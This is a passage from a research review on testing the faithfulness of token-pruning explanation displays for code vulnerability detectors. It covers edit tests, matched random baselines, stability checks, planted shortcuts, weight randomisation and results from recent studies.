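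Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible for any two of three common measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity tests whether importance scores correctly predict how much the output will change when the input does. They argue that the term "faithfulness" does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that a measure needs to match the claim. For a retained-token display, sufficiency fits the claim that the kept tokens are enough for the prediction. Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness fully tests the claim that the struck-out code did not matter, because deleting code is only one of many ways to change it.

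Faithfulness measures also often disagree in practice. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for FEVER and for film reviews, simple gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that score best on decision flip, the share of important tokens that must be removed before the label changes, can score worst on sufficiency.

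Faithfulness tests can conflict even when they give only yes-or-no verdicts. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two tests of whether a language model's written explanations are faithful. On the ECQA question set, the tests gave different verdicts on an average of 48% of the explanations, ranging from 36% to 54% across four models. Written explanations differ from highlighted tokens, so this rate may not carry over to displays. But it is a good reason to report several measures and to choose them before looking at the results.

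### Edit only the struck-out code

The most direct test of a strikethrough is to change the struck-out code, keep every retained token the same, and see whether the prediction changes. This tests whether the struck-out tokens mattered.

*Beyond True or False* (2026) uses a similar procedure to examine whether language models reason correctly about security flaws. Two of its authors marked the lines that cause each flaw and locked them. They then changed the rest of the program by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, and checked that the result still compiled. This produced 100 altered programs. To test a display, a researcher would lock the retained tokens instead of the flawed lines.

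Renaming variables and adding unused code are mild changes, so the test should also include edits that affect what the program does. Das and colleagues wrote separate sets of editing procedures for ten features of flawed code, and a researcher could apply these procedures only to the struck-out parts. In the `strcpy` program, if the display strikes out the relevant code, useful edits include inserting a length check, enlarging `buffer` and replacing `argv[1]` with a short fixed string.

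After each edit, the researcher should check both the label and the set of retained tokens.

| Label | Retained tokens | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The struck-out code did not affect the label under this edit |
| Changed | Same | The struck-out code affected the label, and the display does not show it |
| Changed | Changed | The struck-out code affected the label, and the change in the display may not show how |
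| Same | Changed | The display changed although the label did not |

A changed label may be correct, for example after an edit that adds a length check. But the struck-out code affected the label, so a developer would be wrong to ignore it.

Edits to struck-out code need to be compared with the same kinds of edits to retained code, because some detectors change their labels after almost any edit. If edits to retained code change the label in 40% of functions and edits to struck-out code do so in 5%, the display separates important from unimportant code quite well. If the figures are 12% and 10%, it barely separates them. Recording probabilities is also useful, because an edit can lower the probability from 0.92 to 0.55 without changing the label.

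Passing this test supports the irrelevance reading only for the edits the researcher tried. A single edit that changes the label while the retained tokens stay the same disproves the reading for that function.

### Make the random sets harder to beat

A display can beat random tokens simply by keeping fewer symbols. About half of the tokens in code are symbols such as brackets, and a model can often do without them. A display that keeps mostly names would therefore have a better sufficiency score than random sets that are half symbols, even if it picked the names at random.

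The comparison is fairer if the random sets match the display in token type and position. For each retained name, the researcher draws another name from the same part of the function, and for each retained bracket, another bracket. If the display keeps whole statements, the random sets should too, because scattered tokens are less like normal code. Position matters because SparseCoder's sliding windows affect the scores of tokens near the ends of a function, and because flaws may be more common in some parts of a function than in others. *Explanation Bias is a Product* examines other explanation methods' preferences for particular words or positions, using data in which neither should help a model predict the label.

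In the invented example, the sufficiency score is 0.42 for ordinary random sets and 0.37 for the display. If matched sets also score 0.37, the display's small advantage comes from the kinds of tokens it keeps. A developer would then learn only that names matter more than brackets, as they do in most functions, and nothing specific to this function.

Sets with the same number of tokens can contain different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that measures such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness can therefore be unfair, and corrects them for the information each method is expected to remove. In code, matching the sets by token type is a simpler way to reduce this problem.

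### Change the threshold, the training run and the names

A useful display should not depend heavily on arbitrary settings. In SparseCoder, the last layer's threshold is easy to test for this. If the classifier reads only the CLS vector, changing that threshold from 0.008 to 0.010 or 0.012, for example, changes the display but not the prediction. If the number of retained tokens falls from 60 to 15 over this range, the length of the display is a poor measure of how much code the model needed.

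Raising the threshold also tests whether the scores rank tokens by influence. If they do, editing the tokens that survive the highest threshold should affect the prediction more than editing tokens removed at lower thresholds. Changing the thresholds in earlier layers is a different experiment, because it changes what the later layers compute and may change the label.

Another check is to train the detector several times from different random starting points. If two of the resulting models agree on the label but keep different tokens, either they depend on different code, in which case both displays could be faithful, or they depend on the same code, in which case at least one display is misleading. Making the same edits to the program for both models can distinguish these cases. If the models respond alike to every edit, their differing displays can't both accurately show which code the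 models depend on.

Li and colleagues tested stability by changing a program's style without changing what it does. They kept only the versions that left the classifier's prediction the same and compared the features each explanation method selected before and after the change. The table gives the average overlap, calculated as in the study by Steenhoek and colleagues, where 1 means identical selections.

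| Explanation method | Overlap for DL-CAIS | Overlap for TBCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Earlier method for vulnerability detectors | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Robin | 0.93 | 0.53 |

TBCNN is a network that classifies C programs by what they do. A method adapted from vulnerability detection identified the five most important features in one program that compares two strings. After the variables were renamed, only one of the five stayed the same.

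Robin's overlap is high partly because its training rewards selecting the same features before and after such changes. Stability alone does not make an explanation faithful, since a display that always kept the first ten tokens of a function would be perfectly stable and almost useless. But if renaming a variable changes most of the retained tokens without changing the probability, a developer should not rely on the details of the display.

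### Plant a shortcut

Researchers rarely know what a detector depends on, so they can't simply compare a display with the right answer. They can instead train a detector whose dependencies they know. De Cao and colleagues did something similar with their model that counts 8s and 1s.

For example, a researcher could add an unused variable called `spare7` to 95% of the vulnerable functions in the training data and 5% of the safe ones. The detector has learned this shortcut if adding `spare7` to new safe functions makes it flag most of them, and removing the variable makes most of those warnings disappear. A faithful display of such a warning should then keep `spare7`. If the display strikes it out and keeps the `strcpy` line instead, it shows a plausible reason for the warning rather than the real one.

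Keeping `spare7` is weaker evidence, because the display might keep any unusual name. To check this, the researcher should train a second detector on data in which `spare7` appears equally often in vulnerable and safe functions, so that the name does not help predict the label. If the second detector's displays keep `spare7` as often as the first's, the display is not responding to the shortcut.

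Researchers could plant a shortcut that has no token of its own, such as length or spacing, in a detector's training data to see how convincing the display looks when it can't contain the real reason. Because these tests use specially trained detectors, passing them does not prove that a display is faithful for a detector trained on ordinary data, but failing them would be a serious warning about the method.

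### Randomise the weights

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes this test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced, and compares explanations from before and after the replacement.

For SparseCoder, part of the result follows from the design. The attention layers produce the importance scores before the small classifier computes the label. Randomising only this classifier would scramble the labels but leave every strikethrough where it was. The displays would also stay the same if the classifier were reversed to output "not vulnerable" for every function it used to flag. Because the display doesn't depend on how the classifier uses the CLS vector, it can't show which label the retained code supports. It may still be relevant to the original prediction,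 since training adjusted the attention layers and the classifier together.

Randomising the attention layers is more informative, but a fixed threshold would distort the result. Random weights often spread attention fairly evenly, so the number of retained tokens would depend mostly on the length of the function. The researcher should instead compare equal numbers of top-scoring tokens from the trained and randomised models, and repeat the test with several sets of random weights.

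If the top tokens stay largely the same, the display mostly reflects the input and the network's design, such as the effect of position in a sliding window. If they change, the display depends on something the model learned during training, which is only a minimum requirement for faithfulness.

### What existing tests on code models measure

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of an explanation method for code. The method, FeatureSHAP, explains the output of models that write code from a description or describe existing code. It divides the input into meaningful parts, such as a requirement or a statement. It then removes different combinations of parts, compares the new outputs with the original, and gives each part a share of the credit, with the shares adding up to 1.

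Vitale and colleagues test "fidelity" by adding an irrelevant part to the input and keeping only the cases in which the model's output stays exactly the same. A good explanation should then give the added part almost no credit. The added part is either a nonsensical sentence or taken from another example in the same dataset. This sense of fidelity differs from both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The table shows the range of average credit given to the added part across four models and two tasks, with lower values being better.

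| Method | Nonsensical sentence | Part of another example |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010 to 0.049 | 0.009 to 0.035 |
| TokenSHAP, which removes single tokens | 0.041 to 0.102 | 0.049 to 0.123 |
| A language model's judgement | Not tested | 0.014 to 0.031 |
| Random credit | 0.161 to 0.194 | 0.146 to 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP does well, but the test favours it, because FeatureSHAP measures how the output changes when parts are missing, and every case in the test is one in which removing just the added part leaves the output unchanged. The test also covers only one kind of error, giving credit to the added part, so a method that always gave all the credit to the first original part would score a perfect 0.

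The results for GPT-5 mini, the language model used for comparison, are a more general warning. It received the input and the output and estimated the importance of each part. It never observed how the model under study responded to changes, yet its scores were close to FeatureSHAP's. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5 mini can recognise text that does not belong. An explanation can therefore pass this test by being plausible.

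Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people, mostly students and software professionals, who gave FeatureSHAP's explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The faithfulness question asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the output. Participants could judge this only from their own understanding of the task, so their answers measure plausibility.

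The same idea could still help test a retained-token display. A researcher could insert harmless code from another function, select the cases where the detector's probability hardly changes, and count how often the display keeps the inserted tokens. If it keeps them as often as similar tokens from the original function, it fails to filter out irrelevant code. The inserted code should be short, because the model may prune a longer function more heavily.

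### Accuracy can stay the same while explanations change

Developers of pruned models usually check that accuracy stays high. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) also tested whether explanations stay faithful. They removed up to 16 attention layers, rather than tokens, from five language models and used eight natural-language datasets. At each stage, they explained the predictions with LIME and a related method, then measured the explanations' comprehensiveness and sufficiency on 200 examples per dataset.

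The table shows the results for Llama-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with LIME as the explanation method.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |

Removing one layer left the accuracy almost unchanged but made both faithfulness scores much worse. With four layers removed, the scores had nearly recovered. This is one of the most extreme cases in the study, but unstable changes were common, and comprehensiveness usually fell as more layers were removed. The explanations' agreement with human judgement changed much less, so people looking at the highlights would probably not have noticed the problem.

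Part of the change may come from the model's confidence rather than from which words it used. Both measures depend on confidence, and a less confident model tends to score lower on both. Tropeano and colleagues also tested explanations computed after the prediction, whereas SparseCoder's display comes from the pruning itself, so their results can't show that the display is unfaithful. They do show that the small loss of accuracy Yang and colleagues report is not evidence that the display is faithful.

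### Tests that are still missing

Yang and colleagues report none of these tests for SparseCoder's display. Nor does any other study cited so far report the following for a retained-token display of a code model:

- sufficiency or comprehensiveness, with or without a comparison with random tokens
- the effect of editing only the struck-out code
- how much the display changes with the threshold, the training run or the names of variables
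- whether the display reveals a planted shortcut
- whether the display changes when the weights are random

The closest results come from other kinds of models or explanations. Goyal and colleagues removed single vectors from an unpruned language model. Li and colleagues tested Robin on code classifiers, but not on CodeBERT or CodeT5. They list such models as future work.

Most of the missing tests would take little compute. Comparing a display with 100 random sets takes 203 runs per function: one for the full code, two for the display and two for each random set. For 500 functions, that is about 100,000 runs of a detector that Yang and colleagues designed to be fast. Editing the struck-out code takes far fewer runs but more preparation, because someone has to write the edits and check that each program still compiles. Only the planted shortcuts and the repeated training runs require training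 new detectors.
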